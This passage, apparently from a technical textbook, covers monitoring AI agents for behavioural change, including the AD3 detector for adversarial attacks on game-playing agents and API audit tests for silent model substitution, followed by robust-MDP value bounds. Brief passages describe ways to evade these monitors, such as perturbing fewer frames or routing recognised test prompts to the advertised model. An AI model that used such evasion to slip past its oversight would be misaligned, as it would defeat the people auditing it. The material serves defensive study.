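A simple score can work almost as well as the best possible one if the engineer knows what to look for. Suppose the robot's monitor records only whether each "forward" command moved the robot at all. The probability of no movement rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on the dusty floor, which gives an information number of 0.154 nats, compared with 0.157 for the full record of landings. CUSUM on this yes-or-no signal takes about 60 steps to detect the dust, one more than with the full record. The same monitor would never detect the lurch, because it records a ten-cell jump only as movement.

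## Detecting a change in the agent's behaviour

A faulty or hacked controller can leave every transition probability unchanged, so an alarm that compares only transitions would not go off. To detect such a fault, a monitor has to compare the agent's actions with a record of its normal behaviour.

### An early detector for game-playing agents

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built such a monitor for agents that play Atari video games. Their attacks changed each pixel of the screen by at most 1% of its brightness range, which was enough to ruin the play of almost every agent. The policies themselves had not changed, but they were acting on false observations. The detector, AD3 (Action Distribution Divergence Detector), ignores the images and uses only the order of the actions:

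1. Run the agent for 12 episodes in a safe environment and record how often each action follows each other action.
2. Run 24 more safe episodes. At each step, compute the KL divergence between the episode's own table so far and the recorded one, and set a threshold near the top of these values.
3. In deployment, skip the first steps of each episode, then raise an alarm if the divergence stays high over a window of steps.

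Pairs of consecutive actions can reveal changes that single actions do not. Suppose the robot normally issues "forward" with probability 0.9 and "wait" with probability 0.1, whatever it did before. A new controller waits with probability 0.55 after a "wait" and 0.05 after a "forward". It still waits a tenth of the time, so the KL divergence between the action frequencies is zero. But when the probabilities are conditioned on the previous action, the new controller's divergence from the old one is 0.078 nats per step.

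In Pong, AD3 detected every attacked episode with no false alarms for all 15 combinations of three agents and five attacks. In Freeway, it did so for 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, it missed between 20% and 50% of the attacked episodes because the attacks changed too few of the agent's actions (as few as 20–30% in some episodes). These results cover only ten episodes per combination, and Tekgul and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best scores, so AD3 would probably do somewhat worse against new attacks.

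AD3 did worse in Breakout. With one agent, its precision was 0.7 against four of the attacks, and both precision and recall were 0.2 against the fifth. An attacked agent loses this game quickly, sometimes after only 112 steps. AD3 skips the first 60 steps and then uses a window of 40, so in a game that short it has time for little more than one window.

The table of actions is also unreliable that early. With four possible actions it has 12 free entries, so after 60 steps chance alone adds about 12/(2 × 60) = 0.1 nats to the divergence, by the earlier formula for the bias of the plug-in estimate. After 400 steps, the number AD3 skips in Pong, it would add 0.015 nats. The divergence therefore starts high in every episode, attacked or not. A threshold high enough to allow for this noise would miss real attacks, and a lower one would cause false alarms.

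An attacker who knows about AD3 can also disturb fewer images. Tekgul and colleagues point out that this makes the attack less effective, but an attacker who only needs one wrong action at the right moment could accept that.

### Comparing agents on shared recorded runs

Anyone with access to a language model's weights can compute the probability of any action instead of estimating it from counts. By the chain rule, the trajectory KL between two agents in the same environment is a sum of policy divergences over the histories that one of them reaches. Measuring it directly for every pair of agents means running each agent and scoring its runs with every other agent. For 100 agents, that takes 100 sets of runs and 9,900 sets of scores.

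In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) replace this with one set of recorded trajectories shared by all the agents. They treat an agent as a language model plus its harness, the software that manages the model's history, planning and reasoning. To place an agent on the map, they give it each recorded history and read the log-probability it assigns to the recorded next action. The agent never acts, so it needs no environment. Its coordinates are these log-probabilities minus the agent's average.

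For two agents, let d be the difference between their log-probabilities for a recorded action. The step version of the map estimates the trajectory KL as

KL(trajectories) ≈ ½ T̄ Var(d),

where T̄ is the average length of the recorded trajectories and the variance is over all recorded steps. This is close to the estimator that averages half the squared log-ratio. The plain log-ratio would not work because it averages to the KL divergence only on runs of the right agent, and the recorded runs can come from anywhere.

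The estimate still depends somewhat on which controller produced the runs. Suppose the reference controller waits with probability 0.1 and the faulty one with probability 0.25. Over 50 steps, the KL divergence averaged over both directions is 4.1 nats. The estimate is 4.4 nats from a log drawn equally from both controllers, 2.7 from the reference controller's log alone, and 5.7 from the faulty controller's log alone.

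#### When the error bound applies

Fujikawa and colleagues bound the error under two assumptions:

- **Similar probabilities.** In every history that either agent or the recorded trajectories can reach, both agents give nonzero probability to the same actions, and the log-probabilities differ by at most ε.
- **Similar trajectories.** The total variation distance between each agent's own trajectories and the recorded ones is at most λ.

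The error of the step version is then at most

ε³T/6 + λT_max ε²/2 + μ²/(2T̄),

where T is the average length of the agent's own runs, T_max is the greatest possible length, and μ is the average over recorded trajectories of the summed differences d. A finite number N of independent trajectories adds a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√N.

For the two controllers and the mixed log, ε is 0.92 and λ is 0.43, so the bound allows an error of 15 nats, while the actual error is about 0.2. The bound is therefore useful only for agents that are almost identical, such as a model before and after a very small update.

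The trajectory version of the map sums the differences d within each recorded run, then takes half the variance of those sums. Its error bound is larger by a factor of roughly the run length, because differences at separate steps can reinforce each other when their sum is squared.

#### Good for ranking, poor for measuring

To test the map on agents that are further apart, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Each model scored every model's runs, which measured the trajectory KL directly for all 28 pairs. The rank correlation between this measurement and the map's estimate was 0.95 for the step version and 0.94 for the trajectory version. When the recorded runs came from only two of the models, the step version's rank correlation fell to 0.88.

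The sizes were much less accurate. The step version overestimated the KL divergence by a median factor of 7.5 and the trajectory version by 74. Using 3,200 recorded trajectories instead of 100 hardly changed either factor. One can use the map to find which of several agents is closest to the reference, but not to estimate a likelihood ratio or a detection delay.

The map can also predict behaviour. With 100 models and 500 recorded trajectories, Fujikawa and colleagues predicted each model's success rate in ALFWorld from the results of its neighbours on the map. The correlation with the true rates was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. Neighbours also chose similar sequences of actions, even after the researchers allowed for differences in success rate and size. These results were weaker in other environments, and model size was the better predictor on a set of web tasks.

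A third use is to estimate the effect of a new harness. Adding a component, such as a planning step, moves an agent across the map, and adding two components moves it by roughly the sum of their separate movements. The median cosine similarity between the predicted and measured movements, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.90 on customer-service tasks and 0.63 in ALFWorld.

The map is useful for monitoring because two identical agents get the same coordinates, apart from small numerical differences. An engineer can score last month's version and today's on the same trajectories, then compare the distance between them with the distances between versions known to behave acceptably. But the map cannot show how agents differ in situations missing from the recorded trajectories.

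### Agents that use tools

Many language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and each call has parameters. An agent that directs the warehouse robots might call a "move" tool with the number of cells to move as a parameter. A change in the distribution of this number is a change in the agent's behaviour.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index. One is the KL divergence between parameter values in different periods. Others include how often the agent picks each tool, the order of its calls and how often a human has to step in. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect stability. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference, and Rath reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

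Averaging can hide a change in the KL term. The term has a weight of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, so if the tool parameters change completely and everything else stays the same, the index falls only to 0.917. Even if all three measures of tool use fall to zero, the index falls to exactly 0.75, which still doesn't trigger an alarm. A separate alarm for the tool parameters would be safer.

Twenty interactions are also a small reference sample. A parameter value that the agent uses in 5% of its calls has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 calls, which can again make the KL divergence infinite. W1 avoids this for numbers such as distances or prices, but names and free text would first need a ground metric.

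Rath simulated the 847 workflows using a model of how agents might drift, so the reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% depends on that model's assumptions and is not evidence about deployed agents. Rath gives no separate result for the KL term.

In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) use Wasserstein distance to measure how far an agent's runs have moved from the past runs on which its safety rule was calibrated. The rule gives each run a risk score and either accepts the run or intervenes, for example by asking a human. They choose the cutoff score from labelled past runs so that accepted failures stay below a target rate α.

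If the runs have changed since then, the guarantee weakens to

rate of accepted failures ≤ α + L W1(current runs, past runs).

This result holds with a chosen probability over the past runs, which are weighted by their similarity to the current ones. W1 compares the distributions of numerical summaries of the runs. Each summary covers the request, the documents found, the tool calls and the answer. The constant L comes from the Lipschitz assumption that moving the distribution of summaries by a W1 distance of w changes the average rate of accepted failures by at most Lw.

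This assumption can fail if the summary leaves out something important. Two runs may have almost identical summaries even though one sent a payment to the wrong account. If runs with this error become common, the failure rate can rise while W1 barely changes.

In practice, Opoku and Banahene report the distance between the average summaries instead of W1. This distance is easier to compute and never exceeds W1, but it can understate W1 because the agent's behaviour can change without changing the average summary.

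They also estimate L from past runs by comparing differences in failure rate with differences in the summaries. In one simulated test with a target rate of 0.08, the estimated L was 0.246 and the combined allowance for drift and sampling error was 0.675, so the limit gave little information about the failure rate. The observed rate was only 0.003, but the rule intervened in 97.7% of runs. The drift term is therefore more useful as a warning that the past runs no longer resemble the current ones than as a limit on failures.

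### Models behind an API

Companies often provide a language model only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. The provider may replace the model with a cheaper one, compress it or change its instructions without telling anyone. Customers usually cannot see the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

It is possible to compute half of the KL divergence from the text alone. The definition splits into

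KL(deployed‖reference) = average of −ln Q(x) − entropy of the deployed model,

where Q is the reference and the average is over texts x from the deployed model. With a local copy of the reference, a customer can compute −ln Q(x) for every text that comes back. But the entropy requires the deployed model's own probabilities. On the dusty floor, the two parts are 1.055 and 0.898 nats, and the difference is the familiar 0.157. A customer who knew only the 1.055 could not tell how much of it came from a difference between the models and how much from the deployed system's own randomness.

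Counting how often each response occurs does not help either, since almost every response longer than a few words occurs only once in a log. The tests below therefore reduce each response to something simple, such as one word or one score, and check whether the distribution of that value has changed, without estimating KL. This discards information, but a few hundred requests can be enough for a yes-or-no answer.

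#### A test based on ranks

The rank-based uniformity test is for customers who can run the advertised model themselves. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and generate 100 responses to each prompt with a local copy of that model. They score a response by finding each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of these ranks.

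They then find where the API's score falls among the 100 local ones. If 30 local responses score lower, its percentile is 0.3. If both models are the same and use the same settings, every percentile is equally likely, so the 100 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They use a standard test for evenness, with a 5% false-alarm rate, to decide whether the models or settings differ.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a substitute model answered from 0 to 1 and reported the area under the curve of detection rate against that share. An area of 1 means certain detection at any share, while a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. For copies compressed to 4 bits per number, the areas were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64 for three models. For 8-bit copies they were between 0.05 and 0.13, so the test detected them little better than chance. Hidden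 instructions that removed the model's safety limits were much easier to detect, with areas of 0.86 to 0.90.

#### Prompts where two answers tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs no local model. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the response. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a tied prompt it alternates unpredictably between the two, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

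This makes a small change easy to detect. If the model used to output each of two tokens half the time and now always outputs the same one, KL(deployed‖reference) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per request. That is more than four times the figure for the dust, even though the change might not be noticeable in ordinary text.

B3IT first searches for tied prompts by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. For most commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model), finding a tied prompt takes fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five tied prompts. To check for a change later, it requests three new answers to each, only 15 requests in total, and averages the total variation distance between old and new answers over the five prompts.

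Three answers are a small sample for one prompt. If both tokens are still equally likely, all three answers match a quarter of the time by chance. If the prompts are independent, this happens on all five prompts in only about 1 check in 1,000.

In tests on nine open-weight models with changes of many sizes, B3IT had an AUROC of about 0.90. The best competing method that also used only the returned text reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT could detect even the change from a single step of further training, with an AUROC of 0.87.

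Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its change log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. At the prices they paid, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. However, in a separate survey of 131 endpoints, they found at least one tied prompt on only 78% of them.

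#### Counting unusual responses

A provider might send only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, which leaves most responses unchanged. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case. Like the rank-based test it needs the weights of the advertised model, but it sends 200 prompts and scores each response by

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of surprise.

The surprise of a response x is −ln Q(x), where Q(x) is its probability under the advertised model. The local model gives the expected surprise and the variance at each token, and the test sums each over the response. For a run of 50 moves on the dusty floor, z averages about 3.5, compared with 0 on a clean floor.

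The test first adjusts the local model's temperature until the 200 scores are centred on zero, which removes shifts that affect all responses alike, such as those from a provider's choice of temperature. It then counts the unusual responses, those with z above 3. If 20 of 200 robot runs took place on a dusty floor, about half of those 20 would still have z above 3 after the adjustment. But if the floor was dusty in all 200 runs, the adjustment would remove most of the difference and the test would probably miss the dust.

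*API-TAIL* reports a detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when a tenth of the requests went to another model. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. In one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the test detected nothing even with 400 requests.

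| | Rank-based test | B3IT | *API-TAIL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Returned text, a local copy of the advertised model and its settings | First token of each answer and an earlier record from the same endpoint | Returned text and a local copy of the advertised model |
| API requests per check | 100 | 15, after a search and 250 requests for the record | 200 |
| Local work per check | 100 responses to each prompt | Almost none | One scoring pass over each response |
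| Reported power | Area of 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies | AUROC of 0.90 over many kinds of change | 33–100% detection of the main substitutes at a 10% share |
| Suited to | Checking an endpoint against known settings | Noticing any change since the first check | Finding a small share of substituted responses |

The three power figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the tests. *API-TAIL* includes one direct comparison, in which the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions. However, *API-TAIL* set the thresholds in that comparison to tolerate many possible provider settings, whereas Zhu and colleagues designed their test for settings the customer knows.

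B3IT is the cheapest test for regular checks, but it cannot show whether the customer was given the advertised model to begin with. A customer with a local copy of that model could use one of the other two tests at the start and whenever B3IT raises an alarm.

### Separating new inputs from a changed agent

An agent's actions can also change because its work has changed. Suppose the robot waits with probability 0.05 in an open aisle and 0.5 at a busy crossing. In the reference, it spends a ninth of its steps at crossings, so it waits 10% of the time. After a new customer's orders arrive, it spends four ninths of its steps there and waits 25% of the time. The faulty controller also raised waiting from 10% to 25%, so the KL divergence between action frequencies is 0.092 nats in both cases, even though the robot with new orders still follows its reference policy exactly.

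AD3 could mistake a change in situations for a change in the agent, because it records actions without the situations that led to them. Rath's KL term has the same weakness, since new tasks call for new tool parameters. Opoku and Banahene's drift term is meant to respond to new requests, because a safety rule calibrated on old requests may not work for new ones. An alarm from any of the three does not show whether the agent itself has changed.

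The remedy is to give the reference agent and the deployed agent the same inputs, so that a difference in prompts can't explain a difference in their answers. The maps and all three API tests already do this, although none of these studies tests how well it separates a changed agent from a new group of users.

An engineer who has kept a copy of the reference agent can make two comparisons:

- **Old inputs.** Run a fixed set of recorded prompts through the deployed agent at regular intervals. New users and tasks cannot affect these results, so a difference beyond the usual noise points to the agent or its software.
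- **New inputs.** Run a sample of recent prompts through both agents. If their answers agree but differ from last month's, the work has changed. If they disagree only on the new prompts, the agent has changed in situations that the old set did not cover.

Without a copy of the reference, one can sort the log by type of situation and compare actions within each type. For the robot, this means comparing recent waits at crossings with earlier ones. The comparison works only if the types capture whatever affects the agent's choice. If the engineer does not record how busy each crossing is, they could mistake a busier day for a changed controller.

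When two agents work in many steps, giving them the same opening prompt is not enough to compare their behaviour. One different early action can lead to different tool results, and the agents then face different situations. Fujikawa and colleagues avoid this by supplying the whole recorded history before every action. If the agents run freely instead, a changed database or website could make an unchanged agent act differently.

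Comparing answers to the same prompts does not show whether the model or the software around it changed, because either can alter the answers. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a provider's software left out the space at the start of each response. A test that compared texts character by character flagged every sample as different, then flagged 21% after the researchers restored the space. The rank-based test flagged 19% without any correction.

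To allow for such differences, one can run the reference under every acceptable configuration and measure how much the results vary. *API-TAIL* does this with 16 to 19 configurations for each combination of model and request settings, including different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repeating words. It sets the alarm threshold using the configuration that produces the most unusual responses, so adding a configuration can raise the threshold but never lower it. A higher threshold prevents some false alarms but makes real substitutions harder to detect.

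A dishonest provider can also exploit fixed prompts. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider who recognises test prompts can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one, so they use prompts from real conversations. B3IT would probably be easier to evade, because it repeats the same few very short prompts at every check.

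## How much harm a change of a given size can do

When an alarm shows that something has changed, an operator has to decide whether to stop the robot. The size of the change helps with this decision only if we also know something about the rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a small total variation distance limits how much reward the robot can lose. The Wasserstein distance W1 can give a much tighter limit if neighbouring states have similar values.

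### From a changed kernel to lost value

Suppose the policy stays the same and the transition kernel changes from P to P̃. Let V(s) and Ṽ(s) be the value (expected discounted reward) of state s before and after the change. In both environments, this value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, so for a robot that takes action a in state s

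V(s) − Ṽ(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̃(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − Ṽ(s′)].

The first sum is the loss from a single changed step if everything returned to normal afterwards. The second is the same gap in value one step later. If the absolute value of the first sum never exceeds b, applying the equation repeatedly shows that the gap is at most γb(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals γb/(1 − γ).

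With rewards between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A change of TV in the distribution of next states can therefore change their average value by at most TV/(1 − γ), which gives

|V(s) − Ṽ(s)| ≤ γ TV / (1 − γ)².

Here TV is the largest total variation distance between the kernels over all states and actions. On the dusty floor it is 0.2, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.9 × 0.2/0.01 = 18. This limit is useless because no value can exceed 10. Replacing TV with its upper limit from Pinsker's inequality raises the result to 22, even with the smaller of the two KL divergences.

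The figure of 18 is so high because the derivation moves another 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst at every step, even when none is left to move. The chain rule for KL divergence avoids this. After t moves, KL(reference‖deployed) between the two histories is 0.120t nats, so their total variation distance is at most √(0.060t) and never more than 1. The expected rewards at step t can't differ by more than this distance. Adding up the discounted differences gives a limit of about 5.9, which is still high but below 10.

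The equation also shows that the loss is exactly γ/(1 − γ) times the average of Σ (P − P̃)V over the state-action pairs that the deployed robot visits, weighted by its discounted occupancy measure. If the robot meets the dust in only a tenth of its weighted steps, the limit of 18 falls to 1.8.

Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar argument to justify the common practice of training environment models by maximum likelihood, which minimises an estimate of KL divergence. They also point out that the main weakness of KL divergence is that it ignores the values of states, so it can be large even when the model's errors don't affect the predicted value. For example, if every state has the same value, even a completely wrong model predicts that value correctly.

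### When neighbouring states have similar values

Now suppose that the value V changes by at most L per cell. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the first sum is then at most L times the W1 between the two kernels, and the limit becomes

|V(s) − Ṽ(s)| ≤ γ L W1 / (1 − γ).

For the dusty floor with L = 1, this is 0.9 × 1 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.8, a tenth of the limit from total variation. As a check, suppose the reward is 0 where the robot starts, rises by 0.1 with each cell, and stays at 1 from the tenth cell on. A robot that drives forward at every step then loses about 0.6 because of the dust.

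| Upper limit on lost value | Dust | Lurch |
|---|---|---|
| From total variation | 18 | 0.9 |
| From the smaller KL divergence, one step at a time | 22 | 6.4 |
| From W1, with L = 1 | 1.8 | 0.81 |

W1 helps much less with the lurch, because the lurch moves the robot nine cells from where it should be, and the value can change by nearly its full range over that distance.

W1 helps most when the old and new outcomes do not overlap, and Asadi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it. If a very precise robot begins to stop 5 centimetres (0.1 cells) short, the limit on the harm is 90 using total variation and 0.9 using W1.

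#### What the Lipschitz assumption excludes

The constant L depends on the rewards and the dynamics. If the reward changes by at most K_R per cell, and one step multiplies the distance between two starting points by at most K, then L is at most K_R/(1 − γK). In the example with the gradually rising reward, K_R is 0.1 and K is 1, which gives L = 1. With the floor markers from earlier, K is 0.9 and the limit for the dust falls from 1.8 to 0.95. If small errors grow by up to 10% per step (K = 1.1), the limit rises to 18. The formula gives no limit once K reaches 1/γ, about 1.11.

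The assumption also excludes abrupt drops in reward. If the reward drops from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells, K_R is 1 and the limit for the dust is again 18. If position is continuous, no finite L is large enough to cover such a drop. For example, a robot that normally stops 3 centimetres from the top of a staircase will fall if it travels 5 centimetres further, even though W1 between the old and new stopping positions is only 0.1 cells.

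An engineer who knows where the stairs are can choose a ground metric that puts their edge far from the cells beside it. Bisimulation metrics do this automatically, since they build the ground metric from the rewards. Without such a metric, the limit from total variation is safer because it does not depend on how smoothly the value changes.

Qian and colleagues prove a similar limit for runs of a fixed length. At step h of a run with H steps, the change in kernel alters the optimal value by at most (H − h) L W1. For the first of 50 steps on the dusty floor, with L = 1, the limit is 9.8. When they sum the effects over a whole run, including the change in which states the agent visits, the limit grows with the square of H.

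They then trained agents on two simple grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking, in which the environment replaced up to 70% of the agent's actions with random ones. In deployment, the agents were evaluated without this interference. The more often actions were replaced in training, the larger the gap between the value the agent's choices gave up in training and the value they gave up in deployment. This agrees with the direction of the theory but doesn't test how tight the limit is. Cliff Walking is also a hard case for a limit based on Lipschitz values, since one wrong step takes the agent over an edge.

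### Ambiguity sets and robust MDPs

The limits above are quick to calculate but can be far above the largest loss that is actually possible. If the environment is small enough, one can instead compute the worst case directly. The engineer first defines an ambiguity set, which contains all the models within a chosen distance of the reference. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, give each state-action pair its own ball,

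B(s, a) = { P′ : D(P′, P(· | s, a)) ≤ ρ },

where D is a distance such as total variation, KL divergence or W1, and ρ is the radius.

A robust MDP is an MDP with such a set in place of a single transition kernel. The robust value of a policy is the lowest value it has under any model in the set, and a robust policy makes this lowest value as high as possible. To find it, one repeats the update

V(s) ← maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ min Σ P′(s′) V(s′) },

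in which the minimum is over all P′ in B(s, a), until the values stop changing. This works because the balls are independent of one another, so the worst choice for one state-action pair does not restrict the choice for another. It also makes the method pessimistic, since everything can go wrong at once.

For the robot that may get stranded, a KL ball with a radius of 0.044 nats allows the probability of continuing to work to fall from 0.9 to no lower than 0.8. The worst case is therefore the dusty floor, which gives a robust value of 3.57. The loss of 1.69 is far below the limit of 9 from total variation.

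### The worst average in each kind of ball

The minimum in the update seems to require a search over infinitely many distributions. For both distances, there is an equivalent formula, called the dual, with only one unknown number. If Q is the reference distribution, the lowest average of V over a KL ball, with KL(P′‖Q) ≤ ρ, is

max over β > 0 of { −β ln Σ Q(x) e^(−V(x)/β) − βρ }.

The worst distribution multiplies each Q(x) by e^(−V(x)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It therefore makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, but it cannot move probability to an outcome that Q rules out. The lowest average over a W1 ball with radius ρ is

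max over λ ≥ 0 of { Σ Q(x) min over y of [V(y) + λ d(x, y)] − λρ }.

Here λ is the penalty per cell for moving probability. For each reference outcome x, the inner minimum is reached at a different outcome y only if y is worse than x by at least the penalty for moving probability from x to y.

We apply both formulas to the number of cells the robot moves, which averages 1 in the reference. The dusty floor is 0.157 nats from the reference in KL and 0.2 cells in W1, so we compare balls with these radii. The lowest average in the KL ball is about 0.74 cells. The KL formula reaches its maximum at β = 0.84, and the worst landing probabilities are about 0.28, 0.69 and 0.03. The lowest average in the W1 ball is 0.80 cells, with λ = 1.

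The dust gives an average of 0.8, so it is one of the worst changes in the W1 ball. It is not one of the worst in the KL ball, because a fault with the same KL divergence can slow the robot more if it makes the robot overshoot less often as well as stay put more often.

Dam and colleagues note that such formulas reduce the time for one update to the order of S log S, where S is the number of possible next states, compared with S for an ordinary update. Planning for the worst case therefore takes little extra computation once the engineer has chosen the ball.

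### Outcomes that the reference never produced

KL(P′‖Q) is infinite if P′ gives positive probability to an outcome that the reference Q rules out, so a KL ball of any finite radius around Q excludes every such P′. A planner that uses a KL ball therefore prepares for changes in how often the outcomes Q allows occur, but not for outcomes Q rules out.

Suppose cell 10 is a stairwell with a value of 0, and every other cell has a value of 10. In a KL ball of any radius, the average value after one move is always 10, because the reference robot never lands in cell 10. In the W1 ball with radius 0.2, the worst distribution moves 0.025 of probability eight cells, from cell 2 to cell 10, which lowers the average to 9.75.

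An engineer can make a KL ball include the stairwell by reversing the direction and requiring KL(Q‖P′) ≤ ρ. A radius of 0.157 nats then allows the new outcome a probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.157), or 14.5%. But the same limit applies to any new outcome, however distant, so the robot also has to plan for outcomes such as landing on the roof.

Smoothing also lets the ball include new outcomes, but how often they can occur depends on the reference probability chosen for them. If the engineer gives cell 10 a reference probability of one in a thousand, the original KL ball with a radius of 0.157 allows the lurch in up to 5.2% of moves. With one in a million, it allows up to 1.8%. Using W1 where distances are meaningful, or adding specific dangers to the set by hand, is probably better.

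### Training against the worst case

Early methods for robust MDPs needed a table of states or a known kernel, which ruled out most robots. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) extended these methods to simulated robots with continuous positions and movements. They chose a Wasserstein distance because it accounts for both the probability of an error and its size. A model within a small distance of the reference can be slightly wrong all the time or badly wrong on rare occasions, but not badly wrong all the time.

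Their method alternates between two steps. The first looks for the physical parameters, such as friction or the density of the robot's torso, that most reduce the current policy's reward while staying inside the ball. The second trains the policy in that worst environment. They first tried a neural network as the adversary's environment, but it produced impossible physics, such as a pole whose angle changed without any angular velocity.

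Limiting the distance at every state and action is impractical, so they limit the average squared W2 over the state-action pairs that a randomly acting robot visits. If this average is at most ε, the average W1 is at most √ε. The largest ε in their HalfCheetah tests, 0.03, therefore keeps the average W1 to at most about 0.17, in the units of the simulator's state.

The robust policies were tested on 1,000 versions of each robot, with changes to all 11 physical parameters of a one-legged hopper and all 21 of a running robot called HalfCheetah. For the hopper, most returns (total rewards per run) were around 3,000, compared with about 1,000 for a policy trained with PPO, a standard method. For HalfCheetah, most were around 4,500, while PPO's were spread almost evenly from low to high. A larger radius gave good returns on a wider range of bodies. But on some robots, the robust policy earned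 less than an ordinary one when the body was close to the reference.

#### Searching ahead under a worst-case model

Dam and colleagues apply robust planning to Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible futures. At each point in the tree, they replace the average next value with the lowest average under any model within a set distance of the reference model. They prove that the error in the estimated value shrinks as n^(−1/2) for n simulations, the same rate as for ordinary search.

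They tested the method on Frozen Lake, the grid of ice and holes, by planning with one probability of slipping and then using another. These are the success rates for planning with a slip probability of 0.3:

| Search method | Actual slip 0.1 | Actual slip 0.3 | Actual slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation ball | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Chi-squared ball | 55% | 35% | 18% |
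| Wasserstein ball | 58% | 32% | 20% |

Robust planning's advantage in the middle column is surprising, because the planning model is correct there. No method can beat an optimal plan for the correct model, so ordinary search must have been far from optimal after its limited number of simulations. Part of the advantage in the other columns may therefore come from better search rather than protection against a changed environment. Dam and colleagues suggest that robust planning encourages more careful decisions.

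The table cannot be used to rank the distances either, because all three balls have a radius of 0.5, which means something different for each distance. Under total variation, a radius of 0.5 allows half of the probability to move, so nearly every action may look equally hopeless. The paper reports no results for a KL ball.

The benefit is clearer in a second task, in which a gambler has to reach a target sum through a series of bets. With an assumed winning probability of at least 0.5, ordinary search staked everything on a single large bet and did very badly if the true probability was lower. The robust versions made smaller bets and lost much less when the assumption was wrong.

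#### A simulated treatment

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, measure how much performance a robust policy gives up when the environment doesn't change. They simulate patients with prostate cancer, for whom a policy decides each month whether to give a drug or pause it. The score is the number of months before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size, capped at 65.

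Their ambiguity set consists of mixtures of 32 versions of the disease, which differ in how fast the tumour grows and how strongly its cells compete. It is neither a KL ball nor a W1 ball. An adversary chooses the version in a fraction ρ of months, on average, and the simulator picks one at random in the others. The probabilities of the 32 versions are therefore within ρ of uniform in total variation.

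| Test condition | Ordinary policy | Robust policy, trained with ρ = 0.1 | Robust policy, trained with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4 months | 48.1 months | 48.5 months |
| Random versions, no adversary | 45.7 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Adversary chooses 25% of months | 39.1 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Adversary chooses 50% of months | 31.0 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| Adversary chooses every month | 17.5 | 23.4 | 25.1 |

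The robust policies lose about two months if the original model is right, and gain at least five months in every other row. Much of the gain appears even without an adversary, so seeing varied patients during training matters at least as much as preparing for the worst ones. The robust policies also did better on 32 new versions of the disease drawn from the same distribution. But all the patients were simulated, and a real patient may differ from the model in ways that no mixture of the 32 versions covers.

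The robust policy also helped against a kind of change it wasn't trained for. When the blood test that guides treatment had random errors of up to about 20%, a robust policy trained with ρ = 0.25 achieved 38.7 months, compared with 33.0 for the ordinary policy. A policy trained specifically with such errors achieved 44.5 months.

### Choosing the radius

If the only concern is that the reference comes from a limited log, the radius should cover the sampling error. For the robot's three landings, the KL radius at 95% confidence is about 0.06 nats with a log of 50 moves and 0.003 nats with 1,000. Fournier and Guillin's bound gives a radius for W1, but it is usually much larger than necessary. Neither radius covers changes that happen after the log ends.

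An engineer can prepare for future changes by measuring how far the environment has moved in the past, for example on dusty days or after a change of tyres, and choosing a radius that covers most of those changes. The engineer can also start from an acceptable loss. With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, keeping the loss below 0.9 requires a W1 of at most 0.1 cells. If the environment is likely to move further than that, a larger radius won't make the fixed policy safe, and the engineer has to find a better policy or monitor more closely.

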